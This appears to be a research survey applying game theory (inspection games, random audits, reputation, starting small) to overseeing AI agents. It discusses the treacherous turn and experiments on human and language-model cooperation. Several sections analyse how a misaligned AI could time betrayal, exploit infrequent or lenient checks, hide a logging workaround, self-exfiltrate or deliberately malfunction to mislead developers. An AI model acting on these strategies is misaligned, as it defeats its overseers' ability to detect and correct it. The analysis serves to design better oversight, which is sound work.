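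In their model, pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In each round, both get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. A pair plays 50 rounds on average. Of the five strategies, one always cooperates and one always defects. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, losing 0.25 points each round to check what that move was. The trusting strategy plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then keeps cooperating but checks only a quarter of the time, returning to tit-for-tat if it discovers a defection. The fifth strategy is the betrayer already described, which cooperates until its partner relaxes its checking and then always defects.

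Players tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try a new strategy at random. Han and colleagues measured how much of the time all 100 players used each strategy. When checking cost nothing, tit-for-tat and the trusting strategy were both common. As the cost rose, tit-for-tat declined, and the trusting strategy was the most common until the cost reached about 0.3. Above that, players who always defected took over.

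The trusting strategy did best with a moderate amount of checking. Frequent checks reduced its payoff too much, while infrequent checks let betrayers exploit trust for longer. Under the deterrence condition for repeated play, a partner that cared only about its own total payoff would gain from betrayal if checks came less often than about once in 49 rounds. But when Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs from the game by 1,000 and shortened the game to 20 rounds, betrayers became by far the most common type, even though trusting players still checked a quarter of the time. In longer games, the trusting strategy could survive high stakes.

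#### Overlooking mistakes

In their later paper, Perret and colleagues applied the same strategies to other kinds of games and allowed players to make mistakes. When mistakes are possible, checking less also helps keep cooperation going. Between two tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection provokes retaliation and cooperation breaks down. But a trusting player doesn't notice a mistake in a round it doesn't check, so it keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game described above, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2–3% of rounds.

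The same tolerance protects a partner that defects on purpose, if it does so rarely. Suppose a partner defects in 2% of rounds after winning trust, and the trusting player checks a quarter of all rounds. The chance of discovery is then 0.5% per round, so the partner has a 79% chance of never being caught over the remaining 47 rounds of a 50-round game. An honest partner that made mistakes at the same rate would have the same chance.

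Perret and colleagues compare the betrayer to a scheming AI, which appears aligned until its developers relax their oversight. However, their betrayer defects in every round once it starts, so the first check after that exposes it. How often to check also depends on the game. Reducing checks from one round in four to one in 25 increased cooperation in games where the temptation to defect was mild but decreased it in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers didn't let the frequency of checks evolve in their model, and they assumed that nobody could regain lost trust.

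#### Users and developers

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to the relationship between AI users and developers, where only the users check. A developer supplies either a safe system or an unsafe one. A safe system costs the developer more, and regulators penalize the developer for releasing an unsafe one.

Each user follows one of five strategies. Some always adopt the system and others never do. A tit-for-tat user adopts at first and continues only if the last round was safe, so it checks every round. A trusting user does the same until it has seen three safe rounds, then adopts unconditionally and checks only a quarter of the time. A distrustful user checks every round until it has seen three unsafe ones, then stops adopting and checks only a quarter of the time to see whether the developer has improved.

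The table gives the average payoffs per round over ten rounds, calculated from the paper's formulas. A safe system gives its user a payoff of 4, and an unsafe one gives −0.8. A developer gains 4 from each adoption and loses 0.5 by making the system safe. The penalty is 0.1, and each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.5.

| User's strategy | User, safe system | Developer, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, unsafe system |
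|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Trusting | 3.76 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Distrustful | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.32 | 0.39 |

If everyone always adopts, a developer does better with an unsafe system, earning 3.9 instead of 3.5. But a user who checks will abandon an unsafe system after one round, which cuts the developer's income from that user to 0.39. Safety becomes the developer's better choice once about 11% of users check and the rest always adopt. Once developers are safe, though, each user earns more by not checking, so the share of users who check tends to fall. This is the inspection game again, with the added problem that each user would rather leave the checking to others.

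In their analysis of very large populations, Bashir and colleagues identify three simple long-run outcomes:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts. This is stable if an unsafe system harms its users.
- Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts anyway. This is stable if even an unsafe system has some benefit for users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everyone adopts. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

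In the last case no user needs to check, because the penalty alone keeps developers safe. With a penalty of only 0.1, the outcome of the simulations depended on the cost of checking. When the cost was low, developers became safe and distrustful users were the most common. At a cost of 0.5, behavior cycled as users relaxed, developers became unsafe, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and adoption collapsed.

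#### Developers that are unsafe only occasionally

A developer in this model is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so one check reveals which kind the user has. But a developer that is unsafe only occasionally, say in one round in 100, has a 97% chance of passing the three checks that a trusting user makes at the start. Over ten rounds, that user makes fewer than five checks on average and has about a 5% chance of seeing anything wrong.

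Occasional cheating is also harder to deter. Suppose a developer waits until its users trust it and then supplies an unsafe system for one round, saving 0.4 after the penalty. Each trusting user has a one-in-four chance of noticing, and if she does, she refuses the system for one round and then returns. The developer loses 4 from each refusal, so its expected loss is 1 per trusting user. If the other users always adopt, at least 40% of users must follow the trusting strategy to deter this cheating, compared with 11% to deter a developer that is always unsafe. If trusting users checked only one round in 20, the expected loss would be 0.2 per trusting user, and the developer would gain by cheating even if every user followed the trusting strategy.

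Users might not mind rare lapses. With these payoffs, one unsafe round in 100 lowers a user's payoff by less than 0.05 per round, far less than checking every time would. Rare lapses matter to users only if each one does much more harm than it does in the model.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error. These learners tried a random strategy 1% of the time, which kept some users checking. Most developers then stayed safe even at checking costs that caused a collapse in the other simulations. When the learners tried random strategies 10% of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe even when a check cost 2. The random checks helped because they continued when checking no longer seemed worthwhile. A principal could get the same benefit by setting her audit rate in advance.

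### Committing to random audits

In the inspection game with g = 5 and P = 95, a strategic agent stops cheating if the firm audits slightly more than 5% of tasks. Each audit costs 1, so this costs about 0.05 per task, a twentieth of what the firm loses in equilibrium. But once the agent stops cheating, the audits find nothing, and the firm would rather save the money by skipping them. If the agent expects this, the audits no longer deter it. The firm therefore has to commit to auditing even though it expects to find no cheating.

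Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out how a principal who can commit should time her inspections. In their model, the quality of a firm's product switches between high and low, and more effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and an inspection reveals the truth. The firm makes a full effort only if the next inspection is likely to come soon enough. If T is the time until then, the condition is that at every moment

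average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ Q.

Here r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and Q is higher when effort is more costly. A higher λ makes today's effort less likely to affect what an inspection far in the future finds.

If the principal wants only to motivate the firm, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random at a constant rate of (r + λ)Q/(1 − Q). For example, if r + λ is 1 per year and Q is 0.5, she needs one inspection a year on average. With a fixed schedule, she would have to inspect about every eight months. Random inspections can be less frequent because they keep the firm's incentive to work constant. Under a fixed schedule, that incentive is weakest just after an inspection, so inspections must be close enough together to motivate the firm then, which is closer than necessary the rest of the time.

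If she mainly wants information, a fixed schedule is better, because an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to reveal anything new. When both aims matter, the best policy can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, she waits for a period, inspects with some probability when it ends, and if she doesn't inspect then, inspects at random at a constant rate.

A principal should be careful about copying the model's period without inspections. It works in the model because neglect during that time can lower the quality found at a later inspection. But a coding agent that copies a customer database may leave no sign of it in its next task, so if audits cover only current work, the agent could cheat just after each one without being caught. The period is less dangerous if the firm keeps complete logs and its audits can examine any earlier task.

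#### How a principal can bind herself

Varas and colleagues suggest several ways to make such a commitment hold. A law can require the inspections, as American aviation rules require an annual inspection of aircraft. A principal with many agents can promise to inspect a fixed fraction of them in every period. A software firm could similarly promise to audit, say, five of every 1,000 tasks, chosen by a random draw that its reviewers don't control. A single unaudited task doesn't show whether the firm has kept its promise, but anyone with access to the audit log can check by counting the audits.

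The agent can also hold the principal to a promise to inspect, by no longer making an effort if the principal stops inspecting. A fixed schedule makes this simpler because a missed date is obvious. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a principal who relies on such incentives and an agent who is supposed to report its own violations. They find that in the principal's best equilibrium, inspections are periodic rather than random and pause while the agent reports that it isn't complying. A principal who cannot commit may therefore have to accept a predictable schedule.

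A principal may also be able to choose what kind of evidence her monitoring produces. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) models a principal who commits in advance to a method of monitoring and a plan for keeping or dismissing the agent. To motivate lasting effort, she should look for rare signs of misconduct and dismiss the agent as soon as one appears. Over time, these signs should become rarer and more conclusive, while the agent's position becomes more secure. The principal reduces her monitoring because she planned to from the start, not because a clean record has reassured her.

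#### What the commitment costs

The expense of checking can be small. Suppose the coding agent has a horizon of 10,000 tasks, each worth 1 to it, and can gain 5 by cheating. If honest work never raises an alarm, a detection probability of about 0.0005 is enough to deter cheating. If an audit finds cheating one time in ten, the firm has to audit one task in 200, at a cost of 0.005 per task. If the agent could gain 500 by cheating, the firm would have to audit half of all tasks.

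The audits must also continue after they stop seeming worthwhile. In the earlier example, a principal who is 99% confident in her agent expects an audit that costs 1 to avert an immediate loss of only 0.1. Her reviewers may examine thousands of honest tasks without finding anything, and a manager looking for savings will see no results from the audits. She must also be willing to dismiss a useful agent if an audit finds cheating. The audits deter cheating only if the agent knows about them and believes she will carry them out.

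If the budget is too small to deter cheating everywhere, the firm may do better to announce where it will look. Lazear (2006), cited by Varas and colleagues, concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise. Suppose deterrence requires auditing 5% of tasks but the firm can afford to audit only 1%. If it spreads the audits evenly, a strategic agent will cheat on everything. If it announces that it will confine them to the most sensitive fifth of its tasks, it can audit 5% of those and prevent cheating there, though the agent will still cheat on the rest.

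An audit rate that deters a strategic agent may be far too low to reveal an agent that cheats regardless of incentives. If an agent cheats on one task in 10,000, and an audit of such a task detects the cheating one time in ten, the firm would need 100,000 audits on average to catch it, whatever the audit rate. At one audit in 200 tasks, that would take 20 million tasks. The firm would have to pay for these audits knowing that they add almost nothing to deterrence.

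## Agents that behave well until the stakes are high

Even if the firm in the last example audited every task and caught all cheating, it couldn't deter gains above about 10,000, because it can only take away the agent's future work. A single act of cheating may be worth more to the agent than that.

### Gains too large to deter

Let G be the gain from one exceptional act of cheating. By the condition for withdrawal derived earlier, a strategic agent cheats whenever

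G > dδv/(1 − δ).

Since d can't exceed 1, withdrawal never deters a gain above δv/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99 and v = 1, even certain detection deters only gains up to 99. To deter a gain of 10,000, the firm would have to make deployment worth about 101 per period to the agent instead of 1.

Even this limit assumes that the firm can still punish the agent afterwards. If the agent's cheating consists of copying itself to a computer that the firm doesn't control, the firm may discover the theft a minute later and be unable to do anything about it. Detection after the fact then deters nothing, and only the chance of stopping the attempt matters. Suppose the firm stops an attempt with probability b and then ends the deployment, while a successful attempt brings the agent G and no penalty. The agent holds back if

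G ≤ [b/(1 − b)] × δv/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.99, stopping half of all attempts deters gains up to 99, stopping 90% deters gains up to 891, and stopping 99% deters gains up to 9,801. Unlike punishment, prevention can deter gains of any size, but the firm has to be almost certain of stopping the agent to deter a very large one.

### Honest service as an investment

An agent that expects a large opportunity later has a reason to behave well now. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a person deciding whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, when only the adviser's actions reveal which. In one version, according to *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022), chance determines the stakes in each period. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy, as *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes the model, sometimes tells the truth to invest in its reputation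 and sometimes lies to exploit it. Since a lie exposes the enemy, it does best to save the lie for an important decision.

The running example shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose the firm detects all cheating, δ is 0.99, and one task in 1,000 gives the agent a chance to gain 10,000. An agent that works honestly until such a task comes along can expect a total of about 1,000, compared with 100 for an agent that never gets such a chance. The first agent therefore behaves better on ordinary tasks, turning down any gain below about 990, while the second would cheat for anything above 99.

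If δ reflects only the risk that the relationship ends, about 91% of these agents never reach the task they are waiting for, so they work honestly for the firm throughout and leave perfect records. Sobel therefore saw his theory as justifying long-term arrangements without binding contracts, as well as explaining when an agent gains by exploiting its reputation.

An agent can also hide its abilities. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy whose target already knows it is an enemy but doesn't know whether it has secret intelligence. The spy leaves the intelligence unused for a while so that the target will act more openly. A coding agent that found a way around the firm's logging could similarly save that workaround until it had something worth hiding.

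### How fast the stakes can rise

A cautious principal might start with small tasks and raise the stakes as the record grows. Whether this exposes a misaligned agent depends on how fast she raises them. Suppose the gain from betrayal grows by a factor k each period. An agent that betrays her now gets G. If it waits one period it gets kG, which is worth δkG today, so it waits as long as

δk > 1.

At δ = 0.99, a misaligned agent therefore cheats early only if the stakes grow by less than about 1% per period. If they grow faster, its record is as clean as an aligned agent's until the stakes stop rising.

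This rule is too optimistic for the principal, because it ignores what the agent earns while it waits. In Hua and Watson's model, the payoff from honest work rises in proportion to the stakes. Let x be the agent's gain from betraying divided by its payoff from one period of honest work at the same stakes. The agent then waits if k is greater than (1 − 1/x)/δ. At δ = 0.99 and x = 1,000, the agent betrays early only if the stakes grow by at most 0.9% per period. At x = 200 the limit is 0.5%, and at x = 110 it is less than 0.1%. So agents whose temptation is only slightly too large to deter are the last to betray.

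#### Watson's case for starting small

Starting small can work even for a principal who thinks her agent is probably misaligned. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999) models two partners who doubt each other, and finds that good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. Misaligned agents can betray the principal gradually, while the stakes are low. If she raises the stakes over enough periods, the risk of betrayal in each period can be small enough that the expected benefit of honest work outweighs it. Hua and Watson show that this depends on being able to start small. If the principal could offer only full trust or none, and good types were rare enough, she would never trust anyone.

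They illustrate the choice of speed with an example in which δ is about 0.905, 38% of agents are good, and the rest have values of x between 11.5 and 30. In one equilibrium, every bad agent betrays the principal in the first period. By the formula above, the stakes can then grow by only about 0.9% per period. In another equilibrium, every bad agent waits until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30, which requires growth of about 6.8% per period.

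The principal's preference between these two depends on how much a betrayal hurts her. She prefers it to happen at the start if it harms her more than it benefits even the greediest agent. If it harms her less than it benefits any bad agent, she would rather get 29 periods of honest work first. The first case probably applies to a firm whose agent could destroy its business.

The slow schedule is hard to keep. After one honest period in the first equilibrium, the principal knows that her agent is good, so she wants to go straight to full stakes. A bad agent that expects this will behave for one period and betray her in the next. Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, also from 1999, addresses this problem. In Hua and Watson's version, where the principal can revise the plan at any time, the stakes still start low and rise gradually, and the agents with the most to gain betray her first.

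Raising the stakes over time can also keep a biased agent honest for as long as possible. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies an adviser who shares information with a decision-maker without knowing whether she is biased. The adviser is in the principal's position, since he has to trust her to use the information well. If the possible bias is large, the best equilibrium for both sides makes each decision more important than the last, so that a biased decision-maker has a more important decision to wait for until she reaches the last one. With a bias of 1 in the model, each decision matters four times as much as the one before. Over five decisions, the first carries 0.3% of the total stakes and the last 75%. A biased decision-maker who reaches the last decision does what she prefers, so the method makes the early decisions safer by concentrating the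 risk at the end.

#### What the principal has to control

In Hua and Watson's model, the principal sees every betrayal and sets the stakes. If the firm using a coding agent has only a 10% chance of noticing when it cheats, the agent has less reason to wait for higher stakes, because cheating now is unlikely to ruin its prospects. But the firm will also usually miss the early cheating that was supposed to expose the agent.

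The firm may also not know how high the stakes are. It can give a new agent access only to test data, and later to one customer's records, but a minor task may expose a password that opens everything. The stakes for the agent then rise a thousandfold in one period, and no schedule the firm planned will have led the agent to reveal itself beforehand.

### The two effects of patience

Patience makes an agent easier to deter from small gains but also better at waiting for a large one. The table shows both effects for the simple waiting rule with v = 1.

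| Discount factor δ | Largest gain that certain detection deters | Growth in stakes above which the agent waits | Periods needed to raise stakes a thousandfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% | 66 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 2.0% | 342 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% | 687 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.1% | 6,904 |

A tenfold longer horizon lets the firm deter cheating for gains about ten times as large, but the firm then needs about ten times as long to raise the stakes without giving the agent a reason to wait and cheat later.

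The principal can shorten the agent's horizon by replacing the agent at random. If she does so with probability ρ each period, the agent's effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − ρ). With δ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.98. The largest gain she can deter then falls by half, from 99 to 49, while the rate at which she can safely raise the stakes doubles. Frequent replacement therefore suits a principal who is mainly worried about one enormous betrayal rather than ordinary cheating, which a long tenure deters better. If she is worried about both, she can't get the full benefit of either policy. However, replacement doesn't shorten the horizon of an agent whose successor would pursue the same goals.

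### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in an isolated environment, find that it cooperates, and release it. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. He argues that greater intelligence makes AI safer only up to a point, after which it makes AI more dangerous.

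The AI's growing ability raises the prize in the waiting rule, since it makes an attempt more likely to succeed. This growth happens in calendar time, so doing more tasks per day doesn't change the calculation. If an AI expects its chance of success to double within a year, k is 2 for the year, and waiting is worthwhile if it has more than a 50% chance of still being in place with the same goals. An entry also called *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, adds that an AI below the threshold may sincerely prefer to trade with people because it can't yet get what it wants by force. Good behaviour is then a sensible choice for the AI only until it can resist being shut down.

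Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, because an AI might not mind being shut down if it expects the developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose and lead them to a reassuring but false explanation, so that they trust the successor more. Withdrawal wouldn't deter such an AI, and random replacement wouldn't make it less patient.

In another of his examples, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for years the only way it knows to do so is by being helpful. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It had no plan to betray anyone before that moment, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing. As in the earlier case, the record never contained the triggering condition, which here is a level of ability the AI hadn't yet reached.

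Bostrom's argument shows that good behaviour by a weak AI is compatible with very different goals, but not how likely those goals are, which depends on how training shapes AI systems.

### Promises from an AI that will outgrow punishment

If a misaligned AI would wait to act until nobody could stop it, people might try to make a deal with it beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject this idea in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, an AI promises to spend part of its future resources on human welfare if people let it become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. They argue that once the AI is superintelligent, it has no practical reason to keep its promise, because nobody can punish it for breaking it. This is another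 example of an undeterrable gain, one so large that continued deployment has negligible value by comparison.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to keep a promise because it values keeping promises, as many people do. Humans evolved in small groups where a reputation for honesty was useful, and evolution could produce a general dislike of cheating more easily than a precise calculation of when cheating would help. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same shortcut. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they expect this disposition to break down in a much smarter system, which they compare to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four.

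Even an AI that could bind itself to a promise would have trouble proving it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people deciding whether to trust such a promise to someone buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, she should buy only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. She can't estimate that probability just from the share of salesmen who are honest, because a clever salesman can notice that she knows nothing about cars and bring out a broken one. Similarly, an AI that can tell whether people are able to verify its commitments could keep only the promises they can check.

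A promise can bind without any threat of later punishment if each side can see how the other will decide. In 2014, MIRI researchers published work on programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they meet only once. People can't yet read an AI's weights well enough to see how it will decide, let alone predict what a more capable version would do.

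### Why a misaligned AI might not wait

The argument for waiting assumes that the AI can expect to stay in place. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success today and expects a 60% chance in a year. If its developer replaces four out of five models within the year, and their successors have different goals, waiting gives it only a 12% chance overall. If it acts at all, it has a better chance acting now. The developer has then cut the chance of a successful betrayal from 60% to 20%, and the other 80% of the time, the failed attempt gives a warning. But a successful betrayal would come a year sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

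An AI may also misjudge its chances and act too early. If 20 independently trained models each had a 10% chance of doing so visibly, there would be an 88% chance of at least one warning. The chance would be closer to 10% if they were all copies of one model, since they would tend to make the same judgement. People also might not understand the warning. In Bostrom's story, fatal accidents happen along the way, but investigators trace each one to poor judgement and conclude that the AI needs to be smarter.

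Uncertainty about whether an opportunity to cheat is real can instead make an AI more cautious. A principal can plant fake opportunities and dismiss any agent that takes one. If 99 out of 100 apparent opportunities are tests, an agent with δ = 0.99 will pass up gains as large as 9,801, by the same calculation as for stopping attempts. But this works only if the tests look real, and an opportunity to escape human control permanently may be hard to imitate.

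#### Agents that don't plan ahead

A misaligned AI may also not plan in this way. If training rewards a model for each task separately, the model may acquire habits that work within a task without acquiring any aim beyond it. Such a system would behave as if its discount factor were 0, giving no weight to future rewards, as Su argued about agents that the principal resets. It would not pass up a small gain to wait for a larger one, so its faults would tend to appear while the stakes were low, and a clean record would be stronger evidence that it could be trusted. However, the threat of losing future work would not deter it.

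This reply is plausible for systems that do short, separate tasks. It is weaker for agents trained to pursue goals over weeks, since that training rewards the kind of planning that waiting requires. It also doesn't address Bostrom's electrode example, in which the AI needs no patience since it behaves well only until it thinks of something better.

#### Paying an AI to cooperate

The last response is to give the AI more to gain from behaving well. Suppose honest service is worth 100 to it in total, while an attempt to take over brings 10,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 1% chance of success, the attempt is also worth 100 on average, so hardly any extra reward is needed. With a 10% chance, the extra reward has to be at least 900, and with a 90% chance, at least 8,900. A relatively small reward can therefore influence an AI that would probably fail, but an AI that is sure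 to succeed has to be offered nearly as much as it could take.

The required reward is smaller if the AI values additional resources less the more it has. If the value it places on resources grew with their square root, doubling them would raise that value by only about 41%, and the attempt with a 10% chance of success would be no better than serving honestly for no reward. For the attempt with a 90% chance, the reward would still have to be 8,000.

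Yudkowsky and Soares's objection concerns a deal in which people act first and have to trust the AI's promise. Paying the AI after it behaves well avoids part of that objection, because the AI then has to trust people instead. A principal who regularly deceives her agents with false opportunities may find it harder to convince them that a promised reward is real. She could build credibility by reliably paying small rewards, but the AI still couldn't be sure she would pay a large one.

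## Experiments with people and with language models

Deterrence works only on an agent that weighs the future roughly as the theory assumes. Experiments can test whether people and language models do this, because the experimenter sets the discount factor and monitoring quality, and sees all cheating, including what the other player misses.

### People who know the punishment

The simplest test puts a person in the agent's position and a computer in the principal's. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates until the person first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The program follows the rule of permanent withdrawal, and it detects every defection with no false alarms. In each round, both sides earn 75 points if they both cooperate and 30 if they both defect. If only one defects,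 the defector earns 120 and the cooperator earns 15.

A player who defects therefore gains 45 points immediately and loses 45 points in every later round. By the condition for withdrawal derived earlier, cooperating is the better choice when δ, the known probability that the game continues for another round, is above 0.5. Since δ stays the same throughout a game, if cooperating is best in the first round, it is best in every round.

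The participants were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers. Each played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7. They first had to pass a quiz on the rules. Before every choice, the screen showed what the program was about to do.

Even so, only two students and one online worker made the best choice in all 48 rounds, and about 90% of each group made at least seven mistakes. The share who cooperated in the first round rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7 among students, and from 26% to 74% among online workers, with no sharp change at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, where defecting is better, more than half of each group cooperated.

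That mistake loses few points, since a player who always cooperates at δ = 0.4 expects 125 points instead of 140. The opposite mistake loses more, since a player who defects from the start at δ = 0.7 expects 190 points instead of 250. About a quarter of the participants defected in their first round at δ = 0.7.

Duffy and colleagues explain these results with a model of inattention. Each player forms only a rough impression of what cooperation is worth in the current game, and partly falls back on what it is usually worth outside the laboratory. The rougher the impression, the more the player relies on that usual value. Consistent with the model, people who scored higher on a reasoning test earned more and came closer to the best strategy. A separate measure of personal patience predicted cooperation only among those with lower scores. If the model is right, a principal whose penalties make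 honesty only slightly better for the agent than cheating should expect many human agents to cheat anyway, so she needs to set higher penalties.

Some players also cooperated for a while and then defected in the round they guessed would be the last. This "end-timing" can't help them, because the chance of another round is the same however long the game has lasted, yet it became more common with experience. In theory, an uncertain end date prevents cooperation from unravelling, but it evidently doesn't stop people from trying to guess the date. Roughly half of the participants also went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, which was pointless against a program that never cooperates again after a defection.

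Another group of students played with generally higher values of δ. At δ = 0.85, 78% of them cooperated in the first round, and 3% played perfectly throughout. Even at δ = 0.85, a game lasts fewer than seven rounds on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about relationships that span thousands of tasks. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to AI systems, since a language model that can do the algebra might come closer to the theory than these participants did.

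### People who see unreliable reports

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) kept the payoffs and the discount factor fixed and changed only what the players could see. Its 206 participants at New York University played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 90% chance of another round after each round. One group saw the partner's actions exactly. In a second group, a report on each action was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both reports. In a third group, the reports were equally unreliable, but each player saw only the one about the partner. In the terms used so far, the second and third groups had d = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

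The table shows how often the participants cooperated in the last four games of each session, when they had had time to learn.

| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions | 65% | 46% |
| Unreliable reports, seen by both | 73% | 58% |
| Unreliable reports, each seen by one player | 61% | 46% |

Unreliable reports did not reduce cooperation, and when both players saw them, cooperation over all rounds was significantly higher than with perfect information. The most surprising result is that participants also cooperated when the reports were private, and their first-round cooperation rate was well above what earlier single-round experiments would predict. Theorists have found cooperation very hard to sustain with private reports because neither player knows what the other has seen.

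They managed this by overlooking some bad reports. The most common cooperative strategies punished the first defection when information was perfect, but waited for more evidence when reports were unreliable. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette's 2019 article of the same title likewise concludes that players use more lenient and more complex strategies when monitoring is imperfect, and that this limits the damage from noise. If both players instead switched to permanent defection after the first bad report about either of them, they would keep only about 37% of the gains from full cooperation, because 19% of rounds in which both cooperate still produce at least one bad report.

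Leniency also makes an occasional defection less likely to be punished. An isolated defection produces a bad report 90% of the time, but if the other player punishes only after two bad reports in a row, it leads to punishment only when an honest round just before or after it also produces one. The chance of both is about 17%. With these payoffs, that is still enough to deter a player who expects ten rounds, because defecting gains 8 points and losing cooperation means about 22 fewer points in every later round. It would not be enough if defecting gained much more.

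The participants departed from the theory in another way. In one equilibrium that theorists have constructed for private reports, each player keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting by cooperating more often after a good report than after a bad one. The difference must be larger when the reports are less reliable. With these payoffs, it should be about 29 percentage points when reports are perfect and 37 when one in ten is wrong. But the participants reacted more strongly to perfect information than to unreliable reports, which seems sensible but means they were not playing this equilibrium.

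Noise can affect the action itself instead of the report. In the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), players who meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. Their partners saw the action but not the intention, much as a firm may see a coding agent's fault without knowing whether it was deliberate. People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium. In those conditions, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection. The *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

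These findings support a principal's excusing an isolated fault, at least when most faults are honest mistakes. But Aoyagi and colleagues paired their participants with each other, so their results don't measure how much an opponent programmed to cheat just rarely enough to be excused could take from a lenient partner.

### Hidden types and changing partners

Reputation theory predicts that a small chance of facing a trustworthy partner can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is the last. Duffy and colleagues describe a direct test of this by Andreoni and Miller (1993). Participants played a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length and knew the probability that their opponent was a program playing tit-for-tat rather than another person. They cooperated more when that probability was higher, which is the direction the theory predicts.

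A reputation also has to reach the people whose trust matters. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), which Aoyagi and colleagues discuss, some participants kept the same partner throughout a game. Others changed partners every round within a group of six or 14 and couldn't see how a new partner had treated others. The fixed pairs cooperated, but the changing groups did not sustain cooperation, although in theory they could have, because a single defection could set off a chain of retaliation that eventually reached the defector. An AI system that serves many customers is in a similar position if they don't share their records. Each customer may deal with it only a few times, and cheating one of them has little effect on how the others treat it.

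### A language model that reports its confidence

Arghal and colleagues' *The Confidence Game* combines a reputation model with an experiment on a language model. The paper's agent cheats by exaggerating its chance of success so that the user will delegate to it.

#### The two-round game

In each of two rounds, the user has a task and the agent privately learns whether it is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent then reports high or low confidence. If the user delegates the task, she pays the agent a fee of 0.10 whether or not it succeeds, and receives 1 if it does. If she does the task herself, she always succeeds, but the effort costs her 0.50. She therefore wants to delegate when the agent's chance of success is at least 60%, which is true only of the easy tasks.

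The user is uncertain about both the agent's honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most. A high-ability agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a low-ability agent only 20%. A single report can make the user more confident of the agent's honesty and less confident of its ability. Suppose the user initially assigns a 50% probability to honesty and 50% to high ability, and expects strategic agents always to claim high confidence. A report of low confidence then proves that the agent is honest, but it reduces the probability of high ability to 20%.

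The user should act on a high report if it is at least 1.8 times as likely to come from an easy task as from a bluff on a hard one. In the same example the ratio is 2, so she delegates. If the agent then fails, the probability that it is honest drops from 50% to 13%, the ratio falls to about 0.8, and she doesn't delegate in the second round. Arghal and colleagues call a reputation fragile if one failure ends delegation in this way, and robust if it survives one failure.

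In the second round, a strategic agent that the user still trusts has nothing left to lose, so it claims high confidence on every task. If its reputation is robust, it does the same in the first round. With a fragile reputation, a bluff on a hard task earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of costing the agent its second fee. Let the first fee have weight 1 − δ and the second, which stands for the rest of the relationship, weight δ. (Arghal and colleagues use δ for the weight on the present, so their values are reversed here.) The agent then bluffs on every hard task if

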